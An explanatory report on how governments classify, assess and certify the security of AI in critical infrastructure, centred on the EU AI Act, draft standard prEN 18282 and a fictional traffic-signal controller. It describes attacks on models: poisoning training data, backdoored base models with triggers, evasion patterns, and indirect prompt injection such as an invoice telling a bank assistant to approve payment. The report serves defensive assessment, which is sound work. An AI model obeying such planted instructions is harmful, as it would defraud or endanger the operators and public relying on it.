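# How governments assess and certify the security of AI in critical infrastructure

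## What is being secured and who is responsible for it

Critical infrastructure is the services and assets whose disruption would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. It usually includes payment systems, hospitals, railways and power grids, and in some countries it also includes factories. The organisations that run these services increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in their operations. A bank may use it to stop fraudulent payments, a hospital to read scans, and a factory to control a production line. Anyone who can manipulate such a system can disrupt the service that depends on it, so governments have started to ask for evidence that these systems can withstand manipulation, some through legal requirements and others through voluntary requests.

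*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

### Which services count as critical

Governments define critical infrastructure differently. The US definition, which Congress enacted shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) treats the statute as the common reference point for federal agencies. The British definition, given on the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA)'s *Contact Us* page, also includes the essential workers who run the systems.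 Australia's includes supply chains and takes into account how long an outage would last. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, names sectors and sorts the firms in them largely by size, relying less on a test of harm.

| | United States | EU (NIS2) | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes; Treasury leads | Yes, upper tier | Yes | Yes |
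| Healthcare | Yes; Health and Human Services leads | Yes, upper tier | Yes | Yes |
| Transport | Yes; Homeland Security and Transportation lead | Yes, upper tier | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturing | Yes, as "critical manufacturing"; Homeland Security leads | Yes, lower tier, named branches only | No, though chemicals is a sector | No |
| Sectors in total | 16 | 18 | 14 | 11 |

Manufacturing differs from the other sectors. The US sector covers firms that process raw materials or make specialised parts for industries such as transport, defence, electricity and construction. NIS2 places manufacturing in its lower tier, "other critical sectors", according to *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The directive names particular branches, including medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery and motor vehicles, and places some makers of medical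 devices in the upper tier, under health. It does not cover factories in unnamed branches as manufacturers. Coverage also depends on size. A chart from the Irish cyber agency, the NCSC, classes both medium and large manufacturers as "important" entities and leaves out small ones, with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue. Large companies in the upper-tier sectors are classed as "essential", according to ENISA's *Sectors in scope*.

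In Britain and Australia, the critical infrastructure lists may still cover a manufacturing plant on other grounds, for instance as a food producer or defence supplier. Otherwise, they do not cover the AI on its production line.

The effect of being listed also varies by country, so an assessor should check it before relying on a "yes" in the table. In the United States, the sectors mainly organise voluntary cooperation between agencies and firms. When British ministers added data centres, the BBC's *Data centres as vital as NHS and power grid, government says* described the benefit as extra government support during a major incident. Pinsent Masons' *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action* noted that data centres became the fourteenth sector, although the NPSA still introduces its list as having thirteen. In Australia, the list shows which sectors a statute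 covers. *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI)*, a guide from the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), sets out duties for the owners and operators of critical assets and advises firms in unlisted industries that the Act probably does not apply to them. Proposals to make AI itself a critical sector raise separate questions because they concern the models, not the firms that use them.

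A list of critical sectors cannot identify which components within a firm matter. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing. Carmakers had to stop production temporarily. The Congressional Research Service cites the fire as an example of how a minor event at one company can spread. It is similarly difficult to identify which AI systems matter, because a bank in a listed sector may run hundreds of models, only some of which could interrupt a payment.

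### Security, safety and ordinary IT security

AI security means protecting an AI system against people who try to alter it, misuse it, steal from it or disable it. AI safety is broader and includes harm that nobody intended. Pendleton and colleagues give an example of a safety failure with no attacker, in which a water utility's AI-enabled control system fails and the pipes run dry. It would be a security failure if someone had caused it by feeding the system sensor readings crafted to mislead its model.

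Ordinary IT security covers attacks that would work on any software, not only AI. For example, an intruder could use a stolen password to log in to a utility's server and shut it down.

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, is the main European draft standard in the field, and it covers only weaknesses that arise from the model, its data and its interaction with its surroundings. The two European standards bodies wrote it to support the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for "high-risk" systems, those in the categories that carry the Act's full obligations. Conventional cybersecurity still applies, but other standards cover it. An assessor who used only this draft could therefore pass a well-defended model that runs on an unpatched server.

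### The attacks an assessor looks for

Most of the vocabulary comes from that draft and from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy prepared for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage (availability, integrity or privacy), what access they have, and how much they know about the model. The examples below are hypothetical.

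Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves. A fraudster who got enough stolen-card payments recorded as genuine would train a bank's model to approve similar payments. CEN and CENELEC also count tampering with data that a system looks up while running as poisoning, so a system with clean training data can still be poisoned. For example, a hospital's AI assistant that consults a library of treatment guidelines is vulnerable for as long as outsiders can alter the library.

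Attackers can also poison a component that someone else has already trained. The draft standard calls this model poisoning. Many developers adapt an existing model, and anything an attacker has hidden in it may survive the adaptation. Model poisoning is hard to test for because the altered component can behave normally until it receives an input the attacker chose as a trigger.

In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model err, without altering the model itself. The change to the input is often so small that a person would overlook it. CEN and CENELEC give the example of artificial noise patterns that mislead an image-recognition system. In transport, a similar concern is that a vehicle's camera could misread a marked road sign that a driver can still read correctly.

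Attackers can steal a system's data or the model itself without breaking in. The draft calls such thefts "confidentiality attacks" and names three that exploit the answers or interfaces a system exposes. In model extraction, an attacker sends many queries and builds a copy of the model from the replies. Model inversion reconstructs pieces of the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in that data, which can reveal that someone was a patient if the data come from a cancer clinic. Attackers also target the hidden instructions that a provider has given a model.

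Prompt injection mainly affects systems built on language models. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of the operator's. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a document, web page or other material that the system will process later. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for a bank's AI assistant to approve the payment. Indirect injection can overlap with data poisoning, because a planted document can contain both commands, which make it an injection, and false facts, which poison the data.

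The lists do not match exactly. CEN and CENELEC add a heading for "model flaws", and the OECD summary of work by Vassilev and colleagues also covers deliberate misuse of generative AI and the security of AI agents. An assessor should therefore record which list a test plan follows.

CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all the risks. They allow a provider to substitute another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies the choice. Much of an assessor's work under such a standard will be judging those justifications.

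### Who answers for what

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The operator is the bank, hospital, transport body or factory that uses the system in its service. A bank that builds its own fraud model is both. The EU AI Act instead calls the user a "deployer", and its term "operator" covers deployers, providers, importers, distributors and others.

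Broadly, the provider is responsible for the system as delivered, including its resistance to the attacks above and the instructions for using it safely. The operator is responsible for the service, which covers what the system is connected to, who has access, and how staff carry on when the system fails. Some risks do not belong clearly to either. For example, if a hospital links a language model to its own document archive and someone plants instructions there, the attack can work because the provider's model can be misled and because the hospital gave it access to the archive.

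Governments seldom own critical infrastructure. It is often said that 85% of US critical infrastructure is privately owned, though the Congressional Research Service points out that nobody has established this figure empirically. In the US, the owners and operators, not the government, are ultimately responsible for assessing and reducing the risk to their own assets.

A sector regulator is responsible for making sure firms follow their industry's rules. A cyber agency provides technical expertise and usually has less power to compel firms to act. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre is the technical authority on cyber security, while a lead government department for each sector identifies the critical assets and is responsible for making sure they are protected. In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates all 16 sectors. It issues binding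 orders on behalf of its parent department that require federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities. It relies mostly on cooperation from private companies, although Congress has allowed it to subpoena internet providers to find out who owns an exposed system and has put it in charge of implementing a law on reporting cyber incidents.

The assessor tests the system or examines the evidence about it, and is responsible for the findings. In a self-assessment, the provider is the assessor. In other cases, the assessor is an outside laboratory or auditor, or a notified body, which is an independent organisation that an EU member state has authorised to do the assessment. The provider and the operator keep their own responsibilities even after a favourable report.

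### What the state can do

A government that wants more secure AI in these services can choose among several instruments. They run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Advice. In November 2026 CISA picked out about 100 vital companies for talks on hardening their systems, as Starks (2026), in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*, reported. NIST likewise offers its attack taxonomy as voluntary guidance.
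2. Voluntary codes. The state, or an industry with the state's encouragement, writes down good practice, and each firm decides whether to adopt it.
3. Standards. These turn general aims into requirements that an assessor can check. In the EU, a "harmonised" standard is one that the Official Journal cites, and following it creates a legal presumption that a system meets the matching requirement. CEN and CENELEC put prEN 18282 out for comment in May 2026 as a draft, which gives a provider no such presumption.
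4. Conformity assessment. The provider must show that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it.
5. Licensing. A firm needs permission to carry on the activity at all, and the authority can attach conditions or take the permission away.
6. Supervision with penalties. An authority watches the firm for as long as it operates, and can demand information and punish breaches.

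Australia's regime for critical assets is of the last kind. Depending on the class of asset, a firm must supply details to a government register, report cyber incidents that affect essential services, and follow a written risk management programme. Systems "of national significance" carry further duties, including security exercises and vulnerability assessments. But the CISC devoted 2023–24 mainly to education, with a limited series of trial audits towards the end, and planned to start compliance audits only in 2024–25.

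Governments also move from stronger instruments to weaker ones. Until July 2023, CISA inspectors enforced binding anti-terrorism standards at American chemical plants. The rules lapsed because the Senate did not take up a bill to extend the programme, which the House of Representatives had passed 409 to 1. The inspectors continued to offer help to plants that wanted it.

Advisory talks also need a legal basis for confidentiality, because companies are wary of discussing their weaknesses in open meetings. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed the advisory council that had allowed confidential talks between officials and infrastructure firms, and ended its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in the same notice. Geller (2026) reports in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that the department proposed a new framework in July 2026.

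### Certifying a product, certifying an organisation, supervising a firm

When an operator presents a certificate, the assessor first needs to establish what it covers. A product certificate covers one AI system, in a stated version and for a stated purpose. For example, it can show a hospital that a scan-reading system passed its tests, but it does not cover how the hospital then connected the system to its network.

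A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures, such as who is responsible for AI risks, how often the organisation reviews them, and what happens after an incident. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management-system standard for AI. A certified company can still ship a model that is easy to evade, because the auditor examined the company's procedures and did not attack the model. In their draft, CEN and CENELEC set requirements for the AI system and its testing, and include an AI management system only in an annex of recommended controls.

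Supervisors oversee the firm as a whole, and they do so continuously. A banking supervisor can ask about any model that affects the bank's soundness, including uncertified ones, and can ask again after the bank changes them. But supervisors check only a sample, so a bank's good standing does not show that any particular model would survive an attack.

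## Deciding which AI systems need assessment and who carries it out

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for all sectors on which AI systems must be assessed and who may assess them. US federal law and British law have no comparable general class of high-risk AI, so the requirements in those countries depend mainly on each sector's regulator.

Classification matters for security because Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires only high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, evasion and similar attacks. Other cybersecurity law may still apply to systems outside that class.

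### Two routes into the high-risk class

The product route, in Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, covers AI that is a product or a safety component of one. It applies where an EU product law listed in Annex I governs the product and requires a third-party conformity assessment. The other route, in Article 6(2), covers only the specific uses of AI listed in Annex III, which are grouped into eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice.

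The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, are the most detailed guide to the Annex III uses. Their general chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

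Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do. Having a person make the final decision does not exempt the system, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. Splitting the system into modules that each look harmless does not exempt it either, because modules that together influence a decision in a listed use count as one system. The same applies to AI agents that act together.

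In July 2026 the EU changed the definition of a safety component, which both the product route and the critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III rely on. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. When a provider claims that a system "only optimises", an assessor should therefore ask what would happen if it failed, including if an attacker made it fail.

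### How little of critical infrastructure Annex III covers

Point 2 of Annex III, headed "critical infrastructure", is much narrower than the national lists of critical sectors. It covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It excludes banks, hospitals, railways and factories, although some of their AI is classed as high-risk under other provisions.

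The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the category further, to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, preventing an unsafe start or triggering a safe stop. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network both qualify, but a tool that predicts network load does not. The assessor should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. A security assessment raises the further question of whether the same attacker could disable the backup.

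Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function when missed maintenance could directly endanger people or property. Yet it excludes predictive-maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines from the high-risk class because other safeguards work independently of them. A real-time translation tool, however, counts as high-risk if transport staff need it to communicate safely with drivers. Providers of borderline systems will probably have to base their case on the details of their installation. The Commission wrote the draft before the July change to the definition, so an assessor should check each example against the new wording.

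Point 2 does not cover AI used solely for cybersecurity. An AI intrusion detector on a power company's network is therefore not high-risk, though an attacker who could stop it working would have a much easier time. A system can also fall outside the high-risk class even if its failure might interrupt the service. One of the European Commission's online examples is a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and lead to supply problems, but it classes the system as not high-risk because the link to potential harm is not direct. Point 2 thus mainly tests for physical danger, and a government that also worries about interrupted services needs other rules to cover such systems.

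For a system to count as high-risk under the draft guidelines, the firm using it must also be a "critical entity" that a member state has identified under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same traffic-control system could therefore be high-risk in one city and not in another. Providers may not know which customers a state has identified, because that status can be confidential. The Commission says providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without revealing its status. Much therefore depends on the operator's procurement department, which should put the requirement in the tender documents.

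### Exemptions that a provider can grant itself

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The provider may exempt it if it meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
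- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The exemption does not apply to systems on the product route or to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things like a person's health, behaviour or economic situation. The European Commission reads the exemption's conditions narrowly. In its view, a system that scores or ranks inputs does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision.

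The provider decides whether its system meets a condition for exemption. Before selling the system, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can request the document. An operator told that a system is "exempt under Article 6(3)" should also ask for the document and check that the installed system still does only the task described there. For example, a document-sorting tool may no longer qualify if it later gains a priority-scoring feature.

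### When the rules start

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with products following a year later, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June, which may be why accounts differ on the adoption date. The regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

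Systems on the Annex III list now have to comply from 2 December 2027, and systems on the product route from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind any provider of high-risk AI, a gap that critics of the delay object to.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. For systems that public authorities will use, providers and operators must still comply by 2 August 2030. An assessor therefore needs to know when the model was first sold and how its design has changed, as well as when the operator bought its own copy.

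### Four systems classified

The systems in the table are invented. Each answer assumes a new system, first sold after the relevant date.

| System | High-risk under the AI Act? | Who assesses it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's fraud detector, which blocks suspicious card payments | No | Nobody under the Act | – |
| A hospital triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by urgency | Yes | The provider; a notified body if the tool is a medical device that needs one | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 on the product route |
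| An adaptive traffic-signal controller, which changes the lights in response to traffic | Yes, if the road operator is a critical entity | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| A factory robot's vision system, which stops the arm when a person comes near | Yes, if machinery law requires a third-party assessment | Whoever machinery law prescribes | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

The fraud detector is, surprisingly, outside the high-risk class, even though an attack on it could let through stolen money or block genuine payments across a country. Point 2 does not cover finance, and the nearest entry in Annex III, on judging people's creditworthiness, exempts the detection of financial fraud. The European Commission reads this exemption as covering a system whose main purpose is fraud detection, even if the bank also uses its output in credit decisions. A tool against money laundering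 is also outside the class, unless the provider links it to credit scoring and intends it for both purposes. Banking supervisors can still examine either model.

Annex III lists triage under emergency services. The Commission gives the example of a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment. The provider would assess this tool itself. A more clinical tool is likely to be a medical device. If medical-device law requires a notified body, the product route applies, and the provider follows that law's procedure even though Annex III also lists the use. The 2026 regulation gives no separate date for a system on both routes, so a cautious provider would prepare for the earlier of the two routes' dates.

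The traffic controller closely matches one of the Commission's examples, and it qualifies because it changes the lights. According to the draft, software that only analyses traffic and suggests improvements does not qualify, because it does not itself change anything that affects safety. That classification would stay the same even if staff routinely carried out the software's recommendations, although an attacker might then achieve much the same effect through it.

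In July, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery, including the robot, to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. To be classed as high-risk, the robot's camera must also perform a safety function or be able to endanger someone by failing. If it only inspected welds for defects, and a missed defect endangered nobody, it would count as quality control and fall outside the class.

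### Who may assess

There are four main ways to organise an assessment. A provider can assess its own system, or a notified body can assess it. A laboratory can certify a product under the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up voluntary European certification schemes. The state can also test systems itself, as China does with generative AI services. The entries below on speed and typical failure are general judgements, because few assessments have been done under the AI Act.

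| | Cost | Independence | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Mostly staff time and documentation | None | As fast as the provider chooses | The provider omits the tests its system would fail |
| Notified body | Its fees, on top of the provider's own work | Partial: the state authorises it, but the provider chooses and pays it | Usually months, longer if few bodies are available | It checks documents and procedures but misses what the product does |
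| Cybersecurity Act certificate | Laboratory and certification fees, usually high for a thorough evaluation | Partial, for the same reason | Usually months | The certificate covers a narrowly defined product or version |
| State-run test | Public staff, plus the provider's preparation | Independent of the provider, but not of the government's aims | Months, by companies' accounts | It measures what the government cares about, which may not be security |

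The EU has providers assess their own AI systems for critical infrastructure. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow an "internal control" procedure that involves no notified body. This covers the traffic controller and the non-clinical triage tool. The Commission can later require notified bodies for these systems.

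Under the Act's internal control procedure, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It also examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the system before it goes into use. Critical-infrastructure systems are listed in national registers instead of the EU database, so a buyer abroad may find it hard to look one up.

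In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Operators would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A study commissioned for the assessment estimated that a firm with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates are older than the final Act and its draft security standard. They also look low for serious security testing, since €7,000 would pay for one specialist for seven days at an assumed rate of €1,000 a day.

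### Assessing without finished standards

Harmonised standards make a self-assessment easier to judge because they provide agreed criteria. A system that meets such a standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that thinks it falls short has to show why. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Without a standard, the provider can still comply, but it has to work out its own measures and defend them.

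In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission then revised it. By October 2026 the two bodies had published one standard from the set. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, did not reach public comment until May. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission can adopt "common specifications" in place of the standards. A provider that relies on any of the standards should be able to point to that standard's citation in the Official Journal.

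The delay affects biometric systems and critical infrastructure differently. The provider of a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III, such as software that reads emotions from faces, may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, a compliance guide from The Art of Service, explains that where these are missing, the provider has to use a notified body. Providers of critical-infrastructure systems, such as a controller that runs a city's traffic lights, assess themselves whether or not a standard exists.

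### What a trial self-certification found

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes one of the few published attempts at a complete self-certification. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald assessed an art installation that uses emotion recognition, in which a webcam reads a visitor's facial expression and the film changes in response. They used an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire that covers six dimensions, including reliability, fairness, and safety and security.

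An earlier attempt had stalled because nobody was maintaining the installation's original software, so the team could record faults but not fix them. This time they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and reassessed it. The first assessment showed that the training and test data contained too little information on race, age and other characteristics to judge fairness. Technical testing then revealed problems with documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance. The improved model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

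The study gives modest support to self-assessment, since the process led the developers to find and fix real defects. It also shows the method's weaknesses. Autischer and colleagues assessed only two of six dimensions and, for lack of time, left out others that they had also rated as medium risk. They did not test resistance to attack. They disclosed this, but a company under commercial pressure might be less open about the same choice. The same team also built the model, improved it and judged the result. They concluded that the catalogue is useful preparation but cannot replace harmonised standards, and a favourable result would not have met the Act's requirements.

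An operator who receives a self-assessment can start by checking its scope. The file should include, for each attack that Article 15 covers, either a test or a reason for not testing.

### What an outside assessment adds

A notified body must examine a system that it did not build, and it can refuse to certify it. But the provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a strict body risks losing customers. A notified body's duties may also be narrower than buyers assume. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case about breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU's Court of Justice held that the medical-device law of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test devices. They did have to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since tightened its medical-device rules.

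Few organisations have experience of assessing both AI and the products that contain it. The European Parliament and Council temporarily allowed notified bodies under existing product laws to assess AI as well, provided that an authority has checked them against some of the AI Act's requirements. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The 2026 regulation also created codes that specify which technologies a body designated under the Act is competent to assess. Separate codes cover systems that process structured data, text, or images and video, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. A hospital that buys a certified scan-reading tool can check whether the certifying body's designation includes images.

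Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product instead of using a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must now also have followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Until those exist, it cannot assess the product itself.

Certification under the Cybersecurity Act can replace part of the AI Act assessment. If the Official Journal cites the certification scheme, a certified system is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it. The first scheme, EUCC, uses the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating products such as chips and smart cards. Evaluators test a product against security claims the manufacturer set out in advance, so the certificate provides no evidence about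 poisoned training data if those claims do not mention it.

A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. One condition is that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The assessor should check that it does, because evidence of ordinary software security alone would not meet this condition.

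### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Suppliers often offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because accredited auditors already issue it. The certificate covers only the organisation's procedures and creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) tries to show how much such a certificate can leave unanswered. It breaks the standard into 159 audit questions and applies them to a fictional company that operates self-driving vehicles. For each answer, it records whether the company conforms, then rates how well the company carries out the practice and whether that is good enough for the risk.

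The company conformed on 89.9% of the items, but only 34.3% of those reached high assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under different definitions of high assurance. Because the company is invented, the figures cannot show how common this gap is among real certificate holders. They do show that an organisation could satisfy an auditor on most points even though most of its practices are not strong enough for a vehicle that can injure people.

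Even a high score on the scale created by Surve and colleagues would not show that a model resists attack. They state that their method does not estimate exploitability or replace technical security testing. An operator who receives a management certificate should therefore also ask for the test reports on the particular system.

### China's state-run test

China requires generative AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment if they could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider assesses the service or hires a third party to do so, then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials then test the model themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that the process could take months, and that one company had failed its first attempt without being given a clear explanation.

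Unlike the EU, China has published numerical pass marks. They appeared in TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, and on which a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, later built. The main ones in the 2024 document are:

- Training data: staff check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of at least 10% of the data must reach 98%.
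- Answers: the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- Refusals: the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer.

With fixed pass marks, two testers using the same question bank should reach similar results, and a provider knows in advance what it has to achieve. But the test mostly measures the content a model produces. Most of the 31 risks listed in the document concern this content, including material that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringements of commercial or personal rights. The document also contains some technical security requirements, but the pass marks do not measure resistance to attack.

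The sampling would also be a poor way to detect an attack. Suppose someone has poisoned one training item in every 10,000. A random sample of 4,000 would contain a poisoned item only about a third of the time. Even then, the data would pass, because the 96% mark allows up to 160 unacceptable items. The 90% mark for answers has a similar weakness, because it measures how a model responds to a prepared set of questions, while an attacker can keep trying new ones until one works.

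## Carrying out the security assessment

An assessor working under the EU AI Act has to turn a short legal text into a list of tests, because Article 15(5) prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark. The article requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

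CEN and CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to supply that detail. The draft follows the order an assessor would work in: circumstances and assets, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and documentation. Providers can also apply it to systems outside the high-risk class, such as a bank's fraud detector.

The draft has no legal effect yet. CEN and CENELEC submitted it on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, and scheduled publication for 12 January 2027. The German comment period closed on 15 July. A second, formal vote would normally follow the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a temporary shortcut that lets AI standards skip that vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut here, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already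 pointed out.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that after each standard is published, the Commission will check it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If the January date holds, that leaves less than eleven months for the check and providers' own work before the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027.

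### Circumstances and assets

Suppose a city uses a controller to adapt the traffic signals at 40 junctions. The controller is high-risk because the city's road operator is a critical entity. Cameras film every approach, and a vision model counts the waiting vehicles and recognises ambulances and fire engines. A timing program then lengthens or shortens the green phases and gives emergency vehicles priority. The provider adapted the vision model from a pre-trained image model that anyone can download, and retrains it every three months on footage from the junctions. Each roadside cabinet contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that switches the lights to flashing if crossing streams of traffic get green at the same time. The city and its test results are fictional.

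CEN and CENELEC distinguish a system's "environment" (the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors around it) from its "circumstances" (the short-term conditions that affect the risk in a given situation). The controller's environment includes street cabinets that anyone can walk up to, the city's network and a maintenance contractor. Its circumstances include heavy rain, a football match, and nights when one person staffs the control room. The same attack that only inconveniences drivers on a Sunday morning could stop ambulances from reaching a hospital on match day.

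The draft has a mandatory annex on AI-specific assets. For the controller, the assessor would list at least:

- the training footage and its labels;
- the downloaded base model;
- the weights of the finished model, which are the numbers it has learned;
- the settings, such as how confident the model must be before it treats a vehicle as an ambulance;
- the live camera feed;
- the software that retrains the model.

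The assessor records who can change each asset. In this city, the firm that labels the footage can change the model's behaviour without logging in to the city's network.

### Vulnerabilities, threats and risks

The CEN and CENELEC draft deals with vulnerabilities before threats. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, and a threat is something an attacker could do by exploiting it. The draft defines "model flaws" as weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation that exist whether or not anyone attacks. "Operational vulnerabilities" come from the system's surroundings, configuration or use.

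The controller has three obvious weaknesses. It grants priority on a vehicle's appearance alone, so a driver could fix a printed pattern to a van to make the model take it for an ambulance (evasion). Its base model is public, and someone could publish such a model with hidden behaviour (model poisoning). Nobody checks the labels on new footage, so a dishonest labeller could mark ordinary vans as ambulances (data poisoning).

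The draft treats risk as a combination of the size and probability of the loss. One false priority call might delay traffic on the side street by 20 seconds. But a pattern that works for one van will probably work for others, and 30 vans at rush hour could block the side streets around a hospital. An assessor who rated only the single call would put the threat near the bottom of the list.

Probabilities are harder to estimate, because a city is unlikely to have records of such attacks. The assessor can instead rank threats by how much money, skill and access an attacker would need. Printing a pattern costs little once someone has designed it, while bribing a labeller is riskier for the attacker. The results go into the provider's general risk management, since the draft does not create a separate system for them. Someone with authority should sign off on any remaining risk.

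### Choosing the measures

The draft has separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control under each of the five kinds of attack or weakness. "Control" here means measures that contain the consequences so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk, a narrower meaning than in most security documents.

| | Van disguised as an ambulance | Mislabelled footage |
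|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Require a radio signal from the vehicle as well as recognition by camera | Have two people label each clip |
| Detect | Compare priority calls with the ambulance service's own log | Run old and new models on the same clips before release |
| Respond | Switch off camera-based priority | Stop retraining |
| Resolve | Retrain the model on the pattern | Remove the clips and retrain from a clean copy |
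| Control | Limit the number of priority calls per junction per hour | Keep the last sound model ready to reinstall |

The radio signal would be the best defence against a printed pattern. If the ambulance service cannot fit transmitters to its whole fleet before 2029, the provider may rely on the other measures, but it has to justify the choice in the technical documentation. The assessor should also check that the hourly limit does not delay real ambulances after a major accident.

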